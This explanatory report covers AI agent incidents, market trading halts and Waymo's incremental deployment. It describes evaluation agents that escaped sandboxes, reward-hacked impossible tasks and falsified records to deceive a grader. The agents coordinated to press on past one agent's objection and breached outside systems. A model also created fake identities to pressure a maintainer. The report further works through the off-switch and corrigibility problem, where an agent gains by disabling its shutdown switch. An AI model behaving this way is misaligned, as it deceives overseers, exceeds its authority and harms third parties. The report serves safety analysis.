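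About 7% of those records contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, apparently as small experiments in deceiving the grader. The records were also far too long for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR found no case of the model lying but could not rule this out. OpenAI set the period that the study covered, which ended on 13 July, before the agents took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

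### The shortcuts were foreseeable

Reward hacking is earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. In an old and well-known example, an agent playing a boat-racing game kept circling to hit the same targets for points and never finished the race. Training cannot favour the intended behaviour if a shortcut earns the same reward, as in the maze with red doors.

OpenAI's later review found shortcuts of this kind in the research model's training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not see. The agent obtained the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result. Agents also probed systems outside the task increasingly often during one training run that contributed to the model.

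AISI also published similar evidence. A March 2026 post on its blog introduced a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of sandboxes. On 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the incident, the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber ability tests.

ExploitGym also gave its agents a strong push towards shortcuts. Its creators estimate that between 30% and 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. From these figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as one that some model had solved:

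(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI could have predicted that persistent agents given impossible tasks would look for a way round them, and that the package service was the obvious place to look, though not which agents would cheat or how. By July, this prediction required little theory, because agents had already done this twice.

The number of agents also made a breach more likely, because an escape too rare to show up in a trial of a few hundred agents can become likely among tens of thousands.

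### The coordination was much harder to foresee

When agents can exchange messages, all of them can use what one discovers, so the number of successes becomes a weak measure of how capable each agent is. Forecasts of rare failures usually treat each use of a model as independent. At OpenAI the agents changed one another's behaviour, so even an accurate estimate for a single agent would have poorly predicted what the group would do.

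The agents divided up the work, and some assigned tasks to others. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the result would help the rest. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

Messages from other agents also overcame objections. One agent wrote in its chain of thought that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. A few agents refused to join, and at least one acted to stop the transfer of private data. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined.

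OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and it suspects that the habit spread to situations where the tool was switched off. The notes left in May were an early sign. Someone who knew only about a few notes asking for missing files could hardly have guessed how large and effective the collaboration would become in July, but the notes would still have been a good reason to separate the agents before running tens of thousands more.

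### Whether product safeguards would have stopped it

OpenAI says that the safeguards in its products would have flagged the behaviour. It supports this with several experiments carried out after the incident:

- The filters that screen customers' requests for dangerous cyber work would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym responses as unsafe.
- A second model, which reviews risky actions before an agent takes them, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record that OpenAI tried it on.
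- With the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold.
- The system that monitored chains of thought by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

The first result is the least informative because ExploitGym tasks require attacks on software, so a filter that blocks such attacks would have blocked the test. The second and third matter more because they concern agents going beyond their task. Even so, a hundredfold reduction would leave seven of 700 attackers, and in July the other agents often needed only one agent's discovery.

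The claim about monitoring depends partly on hindsight, since OpenAI had used its investigation to improve its monitor's detection of exactly these behaviours. It also depends on someone acting on the alert, which did not happen on 27 June. METR did not investigate how well the safeguards worked, but wrote in its report that the product filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. On balance, it is plausible that monitoring would have shortened the incident considerably. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents this way, but not these tests, where it had deliberately removed other protections.

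### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the package service from its sandboxes and barred high-risk tests from reaching the internet, directly or through another service. Untrusted code must now run in a separate virtual machine behind two independent sets of network controls, so that a flaw in one should not be enough to let an agent out.

OpenAI made chain-of-thought monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning training and for all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the assumption behind the June decision, when the test continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also developing systems that would shut a test down if nobody responds to an alert.

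The company also changed its training to reward agents for stopping when a task is broken and to make them distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold.

### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, UK AISI had its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within about an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

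Agents took 19 actions outside the test, on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

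The institute had deliberately given these agents internet access, to match what a human attacker would have, so they did not escape. They also broke no explicit rule about that access, as Anthropic pointed out in a statement quoted in eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. A configuration error had made some of the tasks look impossible without going outside the test, much as in ExploitGym. The error does not explain all the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

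Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The other five models did not misbehave in any of their combined 44 runs, but by the rule of three their true rate could still be nearly 7%. All these figures are rough, particularly because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

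The institute's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recreated the situation in simulation. It suggests that a model may behave badly because it concludes it is in a test, whereas the worry with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been that a model might behave well for that reason. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. A monitor that accepted "this is only a test" as an innocent explanation would therefore have missed some of the most serious behaviour.

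Anthropic had found similar cases in tests built by an outside partner. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four times its models broke into real systems. The company's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed one case from January, which it found only in August. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks. Reuters reported that it resumed them at the end of August with new safeguards.

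UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed the tests and their environments. Staff must now justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default, and they check that the intended route to a solution works. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that these changes were in place and that most testing could resume, though some security work remained.

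### An ordinary failure or a limit of containment

Much of the OpenAI incident looks like an ordinary security failure. Thousands of sandboxes shared one set of login details and one service with a route to the internet. Staff saw warnings and did not pass them on, and the company restarted the test two days after finding that agents had taken over a central service. A skilled human intruder might have exploited all of this. The remedies are also familiar, such as giving each program only the access it needs and keeping systems apart. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's statement was a publicity announcement first and an admission of fault second. Emphasising how remarkable the agents were can draw attention away from who left the route to the internet open.

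Others think that explanation is too comfortable. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic argued that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". The best evidence for this view is the speed of the second breach. After OpenAI repaired one flaw and rebuilt the service, agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart, through a flaw nobody had known about. Repairing known flaws is a weak defence against thousands of agents searching for new ones. KataGo's developers had the same experience as OpenAI when they trained it against one attack and then met a variation.

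The ordinary failures explain why the incident lasted so long and reached another company. With working monitors and a rule to stop when in doubt, OpenAI might have ended it in May or June. Those failures do not fully explain the breach of 8 July, since almost any service complicated enough to be useful will contain flaws that its owners have not found. OpenAI had relied on its sandbox as a guaranteed limit, but the incident shows that a sandbox connected to a shared service has some unknown chance of failing. It does not show that capable agents can escape from any container, because nobody tested one without a route out.

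An overseer who accepts this can either close the remaining connections, making the test somewhat less realistic or useful, or keep them and be ready to detect an escape and stop it quickly. Relying on the models' own restraint would be unwise for now. On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, attempted unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than the company's earlier models had. AISI (2026), published in October, concludes from the institute's own incident that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

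## Automatic halts in stock markets run by trading programs

Stock exchanges pause trading within seconds when prices move too far, without anyone having to notice a problem. The pause applies to every program and person on the exchange, whatever caused the movement.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. Two regulators investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which covers shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which covers futures. Their joint findings, released that September, form part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the central account.

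At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company used a selling program with a target of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

A busy market may contain few lasting buyers, so tying sales to trading volume is less cautious than it looks. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth among themselves and the volume rises to 30,000, the program sells 2,700, although nobody new wants to hold them. On 6 May the firms that normally buy and resell within the day never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, 8% of what the fund company meant to sell. By 2:45 the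 program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, under 1% of the number that morning.

Kirilenko and colleagues compared the day of the crash with the three days before it. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very often and hold little, responded to price changes in the same way on all four days. Someone who had studied those programs on ordinary days could therefore have predicted their behaviour quite well and still failed to predict the crash, which arose when the programs traded with a huge seller that ignored the price.

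At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. It triggers when a cascade of orders would move the price more than six index points up or down, roughly half a per cent at the time. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new starting price. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but this is a single case, and prices might have turned anyway. In a passage reprinted in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), the regulators' staff argued that such a pause gives people time to reassess their strategies and programs time to reset.

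Individual shares fared worse. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in the consulting firm Accenture at 2:46:10, but orders moved to other exchanges, where the price fell to one cent within two minutes, according to CME Group, which runs the futures exchange. Some sellers were trading at "stub quotes", which market makers post only because they must always offer a price. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades were at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40. Slowing trading on one exchange did little good while sellers could use others, just as a check on an agent's emails does little good if the agent can send data through its browser.

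### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million because it had no automatic stop. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a technician who installed new software on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the setting meant to turn on the new software turned on the old code instead. Knight had since moved the part that counted completed trades, so the old code kept sending orders for requests it had already filled, turning 212 customer orders into four million trades.

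Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up. Their monitoring tool raised no alarms, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. In one attempt to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven working servers, which then malfunctioned in the same way as the eighth.

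The account where the shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no program enforced it. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting purchases and sales together, which grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. An automatic stop at the limit would probably have acted within seconds, even if nobody knew the old code existed.

Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its desks traded on test data. It fixed that fault but did not ask whether it could stop mistaken orders with other causes. OpenAI did much the same when it repaired its package service and restarted the test.

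### Limits on size, whatever the cause

Regulators already required brokers to have automatic limits before Knight's loss. Under a rule the SEC adopted in November 2010, a broker's systems must check each order before it reaches the market and block any that looks mistaken or duplicated, or that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the agency's first case under the rule.

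After the 2010 crash, exchanges also began a trial of pauses in single shares that applied across all US markets, so sellers could no longer turn to another market, as Accenture's had. Exchanges later added price bands. They reject trades outside a band around the share's recent average price, and pause trading if the price stays at the edge. With an average of $40 and a band of 5% either way, they would reject any trade below $38 or above $42, including one at one cent.

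Halts for the whole market are older. After the crash of 1987, a committee led by Nicholas Brady recommended them as a "time-out" that would check panic and attract buyers, according to BloombergQuint's *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?* Exchanges introduced them in 1988 and agreed on the present thresholds in 2012. Under the rules in the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the day.

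Suppose that the index closed yesterday at 5,000.

| Time | Index | Fall from yesterday's close | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 4,900 | 2.0% | Trading continues |
| 10:24 | 4,645 | 7.1% | Trading halts for 15 minutes |
| 10:39 | 4,700 | 6.0% | Trading resumes |
| 11:05 | 4,640 | 7.2% | Trading continues, because the 7% halt has already happened |
| 1:30 | 4,340 | 13.2% | Trading halts for 15 minutes |
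| 3:30 | 3,995 | 20.1% | The market closes for the day |

At 10:24 the whole test is (5,000 − 4,645) / 5,000 = 7.1%, which is more than 7%. The calculation would be the same if a war, a false rumour or a faulty program at a broker had caused the fall.

### Whether halts help

The market-wide halt had triggered only once, in 1997, before the pandemic triggered it four times in March 2020.

| Date | Halt began | After trading resumed | Fall at the close |
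|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | Small recovery, then a further fall | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | Small recovery, then a further fall | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | Lower at first, a recovery, then a late fall | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | A further fall, then a recovery | 5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Its members came from the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, with advisers from investment and trading firms. Research by the exchanges' international trade body, WFE, found that returns on average stabilised after the halts and that selling pressure eased. Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020) suggested only that the first two halts might have slowed the slide.

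Critics worry that a halt can draw prices towards its threshold, which traders call the magnet effect. An investor who must raise cash by the afternoon has a reason to sell when the index has fallen 6%, before a halt at 7% makes selling impossible. Buyers who might be unable to resell want a lower price, so the index falls faster. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes a model of this effect built by the MIT finance professor Hui Chen and three co-authors. In E-mini trading from 2013 to 2020, they found that prices became increasingly volatile as the market neared a threshold.

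WFE found that traders tended to hold back just before the March 2020 halts rather than rush to sell. Neither result is conclusive, because a market that has fallen 6% is likely to be volatile whether or not a halt is near. Four halts in ten days are also a tiny sample, and there is no way to observe how the market would have behaved that month without them.

China's experience with halts was worse. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading after a 5% fall, and the rule was triggered on two of its first four days. Critics blamed it for feeding panic selling, and the authorities withdrew it. Chen argues that the threshold should have been wider because Chinese share prices normally move more than American ones. A tight threshold stops ordinary trading after fairly modest news and causes the magnet effect more often.

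Chen saw no obvious sign in March 2020 that the US market had stopped working properly, and suspects that it would have been fine without the halts. The case for a fifteen-minute pause is stronger when buyers have briefly disappeared, as in the futures market in 2010, because they can return during the pause. It is weaker when prices are falling because of bad news, such as a pandemic, that a pause can't change. Chen therefore suggests that regulators consider direct evidence of disorderly trading as well as prices. That might avoid needless halts, but the trigger would be harder to define and easier to dispute.

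### What the stop depends on

A share price is a convenient trigger for a halt because the exchange already records it and a very large fall is at least a rough sign that something is wrong. Few harms have a measure that is both easy to record and indicates trouble. An operator can count the hospital records an agent deletes, for example, but can't tell from the count alone whether the agent is causing a disaster or doing its assigned job.

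The harm must also build up slowly enough for the stop to act, or people must be able to undo it. Some of the damage in May 2010 was reversible, and Nasdaq announced that it would cancel trades more than 60% away from the market price. Knight's losses grew too fast for its staff to stop them, but slowly enough for a computer to do so. If an agent publishes a patient's file, a stop triggered by that action comes too late to prevent the damage. A stop that depends on slow detection, like OpenAI's during the attack on Hugging Face, also comes too late. The stopped state must be tolerable as well, which is also a condition of runtime assurance. A closed market is tolerable for 15 minutes, though hard on anyone who urgently needs to sell.

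Finally, a stop works best on a system that does not change its behaviour to avoid it. The fund company's program in 2010 ignored prices, so it would not have sold faster to get ahead of a pause. The investors in Chen's model do rush to trade before one. A trading program rewarded for how much it sells by the end of the day could learn to do the same, even if nobody intended it.

### Stop switches for AI agents

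Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that this will work for agents. An emergency switch triggered by certain events requires people to specify those events in advance, which they often cannot do for an agent in an unfamiliar situation. Undoing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, and some actions are irreversible. They add that the Act requires providers to design oversight measures but does not clearly require the businesses using the systems to carry them out.

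Market halts partly answer the first objection. Their designers had to specify a trigger in advance but did not have to anticipate the event that would set it off. Thresholds agreed in 2012 triggered halts during the pandemic in 2020. The operator of an agent could likewise set automatic limits on how much money the agent spends, how much data it sends out or how many accounts it opens.

Somebody still has to choose what to measure, and a limit on one quantity does not prevent harm that leaves that quantity unchanged. A cap on spending would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face with login details they found online. Gardhouse and colleagues' objection still applies to harms that nobody knows how to measure and to harms completed by a single action.

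Limits on the combined effects of trading agents may matter more as firms adopt similar ones. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) warn in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that agents built on similar models and trained on overlapping data may settle on the same strategies without colluding, and move markets faster than people do. They want overseers to see logs while systems are running and possibly to have authority to suspend them. A market-wide halt suits this danger because it responds to the agents' combined behaviour, even if each firm's agent looks normal.

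### Systems that accept being stopped

An exchange can halt a trading program even when continuing would serve the program's objective, because the exchange controls whether the program's orders become trades. An agent with access to its own off switch is harder to stop. Suppose the agent earns 10 points for finishing a task and none if it is shut down, and loses 1 point for disabling the switch. If there is a 30% chance that someone will use the switch, the agent's expected score is 0.7 × 10 = 7 points if it leaves the switch alone and 10 − 1 = 9 if it disables it. An agent that maximises its expected score will disable the switch, even though it gets no points for survival itself.

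*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. One idea the paper examines is compensating the agent for shutdown. With compensation of exactly 10 points, the agent gets 10 for leaving the shutdown switch alone and 9 for disabling it, but with compensation of 12, it would gain by getting someone to shut it down. Even when the amount is exactly right, the agent has no reason to keep the switch working or to make sure that any other agents it builds will obey the switch. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements.

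In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), an agent has a reason to let its user stop it because it is uncertain about what people want. Suppose it thinks that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting for a user who always knows best is worth 6 on average, because the user will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. The advantage of waiting shrinks if the user makes mistakes, and in this example it disappears once the user is wrong 40% of the time. It also disappears if the agent is certain that the action is good, even if the agent is mistaken.

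*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves that agents whose preferences meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, even when this means sacrificing something else they value. Elsewhere Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between outcomes in which they run for different lengths of time, while still preferring better results for any given length. Such an agent would do its work but would not sacrifice anything to delay or hasten its shutdown. Nobody has yet shown that training can reliably give a highly capable agent these preferences, so developers would be wise to put the shutdown mechanism outside the program and beyond its control, as exchanges do with trading halts.

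## Waymo's gradual expansion and the limited release of AI models

Incremental deployment means widening a system's use in steps, where each step depends on the results of the previous one. It lets people start using a system before anyone can list all the situations it will encounter. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has deployed its cars this way for more than a decade. Its record is unusually public because American operators of driverless cars must report their crashes.

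### From safety drivers to freeways

Waymo began in 2009 as a Google project whose cars carried trained drivers ready to take over. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, found that the cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had 11 crashes between 2009 and 2015. The drivers were an imperfect safeguard, and in June 2018 a Waymo minivan crashed after its driver fell asleep and accidentally turned off the software (Coren, *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars*, 2018).

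In October 2018, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave Waymo the state's first permit to test cars on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat. According to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018), the permit covered city streets, rural roads and 65 mph highways, by day and night. Waymo had to notify local governments, coordinate with the police, be able to communicate with passengers and monitor the cars at all times. These conditions prepared people to respond to problems but did not set a maximum crash rate.

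Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. To charge for driverless services in California, it needed a deployment permit, which California DMV (2021) issued in September 2021. It also needed approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. Waymo expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) reported that the company's cars had passed a million miles without a human driver in January 2023.

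Much later, in November 2025, Waymo began taking the public on freeways in three areas, according to Knutsson in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. The same month, the DMV widened the area where Waymo could operate. That area had mostly covered the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and the city of Los Angeles, CBS News reported in *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. A year later, the cars were using freeways in five of Waymo's 13 operating areas, Aguilar Prieto reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

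Waymo itself decides when a new version of its software is ready. It tests each version against its own criteria and sets out the evidence in a "safety case", a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to Sierra Daily News, new California rules set stricter criteria for permits, require broader reporting of data, and let local emergency officials declare temporary zones that driverless cars must leave and may not enter.

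### The crash record through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of people driving in the same cities.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
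| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death. Waymo's cars had about three.

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The human figures come from police reports in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, Waymo raises its estimate of the human injury rate. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

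The advantage varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which careful driving can do little to prevent when the other driver is the one behind.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, which left 64 for Waymo's driverless cars. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, the latter close to Waymo's own figure. The overall crash rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 4% higher, though the Austin sample was small.

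IIHS criticises the reporting system more than it criticises Waymo. Companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors. IIHS concludes that the system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. The comparison with human drivers also sets a fairly low standard, because those drivers include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo would like to compare its cars only with sober drivers, but nobody records how many miles sober drivers drive.

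### How many miles are enough

Deaths are too rare for Waymo to compare separately. In 2013, Americans died in road crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. If *R* is the chance of driving one mile without a death and *C* is the level of confidence, the distance is

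n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Here *R* is 1 − 1.09/100,000,000, or 0.9999999891, and *C* is 0.95. This gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891), or about 275 million miles. The rule of three gives the same answer. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are very close to 275 million, but that distance is enough only if nobody dies, and people do die in crashes that a driverless car did not cause. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. If an overseer counts such crashes regardless of fault, as Waymo's own comparison does, one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles and two raise it to about 578 million. An overseer who excluded them would need a death rate for human driving that also excludes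 drivers who were not at fault, which is hard to obtain.

Cars with half the human death rate would probably fail the test of driving 275 million miles without a death. They would average 1.5 deaths over that distance, so the chance of none would be e^(−1.5), or 22%. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%, and about 96 people would die during that driving.

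The required distance also depends on the benchmark. The 1.09 figure covers all roads and vehicles nationwide, including motorcycles, whose riders die at about 20 times the overall rate. Using the 2024 rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles reduces the required distance to 250 million miles, while excluding motorcycles increases it.

Software updates cause a deeper problem, because the formula assumes a constant chance of failure. In August 2025 Waymo changed how its cars predicted the movements of other road users. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Miles driven before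 the update could not have revealed the fault, because the update introduced it.

The strict remedy would be to restart the count after every update. If each version drove 20 million miles before being replaced, a version with no deaths would have an upper limit of 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate and too high to be reassuring. Waymo instead pools all its versions, as researchers often do when they study safety features such as automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable if each version resembles the last, but the school-bus fault shows that a small change can produce behaviour nobody had seen before.

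In Atlanta, one of its newer locations, Waymo's cars had driven 8.6 million miles by June 2026 without a crash that caused serious injury. Human drivers have 0.22 such crashes per million miles, so they would average about 1.9 over that distance and would have about a 15% chance of having none. The Atlanta record is therefore weak evidence by itself. Most of the evidence for trusting the cars there comes from other cities, whose streets may not be similar enough.

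Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not establish safety before the public used the cars, and called for new test methods and for regulations that adapt as the technology changes. Companies that deploy incrementally accept part of this conclusion, because some of the evidence about rare crashes can come only from cars already in service. Other people on the road therefore bear some of the risk of collecting it.

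### Cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's crash comparison leaves out freeways because the company had driven too few miles on them. Its expansion went wrong on freeways in 2026. The table combines Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with accounts of that autumn's events in Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

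| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving. |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day. |
| 16 June | Waymo begins updating its software. |
| 25 June | Cars begin to return to freeways. |
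| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents occur in closed lanes. In a separate encounter on 6 November, a car tries to pass police who are holding back traffic. |
| 9 November | Three more incidents occur in closed lanes. |
| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. |
| 17 November | The order becomes public. Waymo has stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. |

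Waymo identified two possible causes of the May incidents: its software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The second possible cause resembles the school-bus fault, in which the software gave more weight to not blocking a bus than to staying stopped for it. Each aim was sensible, but the cars made mistakes when they weighed one against another in a situation the designers had not planned for.

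The June update, which covered 3,871 vehicles, changed those priorities and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Waymo resumed freeway driving nine days after it began installing the update. In November, the DMV found that Waymo's corrective measures had not stopped the incursions.

Waymo then filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo kept the cars off freeways while it worked on a fix. The other followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions but then briefly lost sight of the officer. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo completed the update for that recall on 6 November. NHTSA had also begun to investigate whether the 2025 school-bus fix had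 worked, since most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

Narrowing a car's permitted use is a common first response when no fix is available. In May, Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) records Waymo's interim remedy, which was to tighten the weather limits on driving and update the maps.

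Incremental deployment worked rather well in the freeway case, apart from the decision in June. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes, and the DMV did not wait for one before acting. Officials and bystanders could see what the cars were doing, and a driverless taxi service can stop using freeways within a day. Waymo went back to testing on freeways with trained people behind the wheel, as it had when it started in 2009. To resume driverless freeway service in California, it must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. That is a better test than a count of miles, because a car could drive millions of freeway miles without encountering a construction zone.

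### Limited releases of AI models

AI developers have released some models in stages since 2019. That February, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version because people might use it to mass-produce misleading text. It published a version with 124 million parameters, then larger ones in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI said in *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Survey respondents had rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, up from 6.72 for the previous version.

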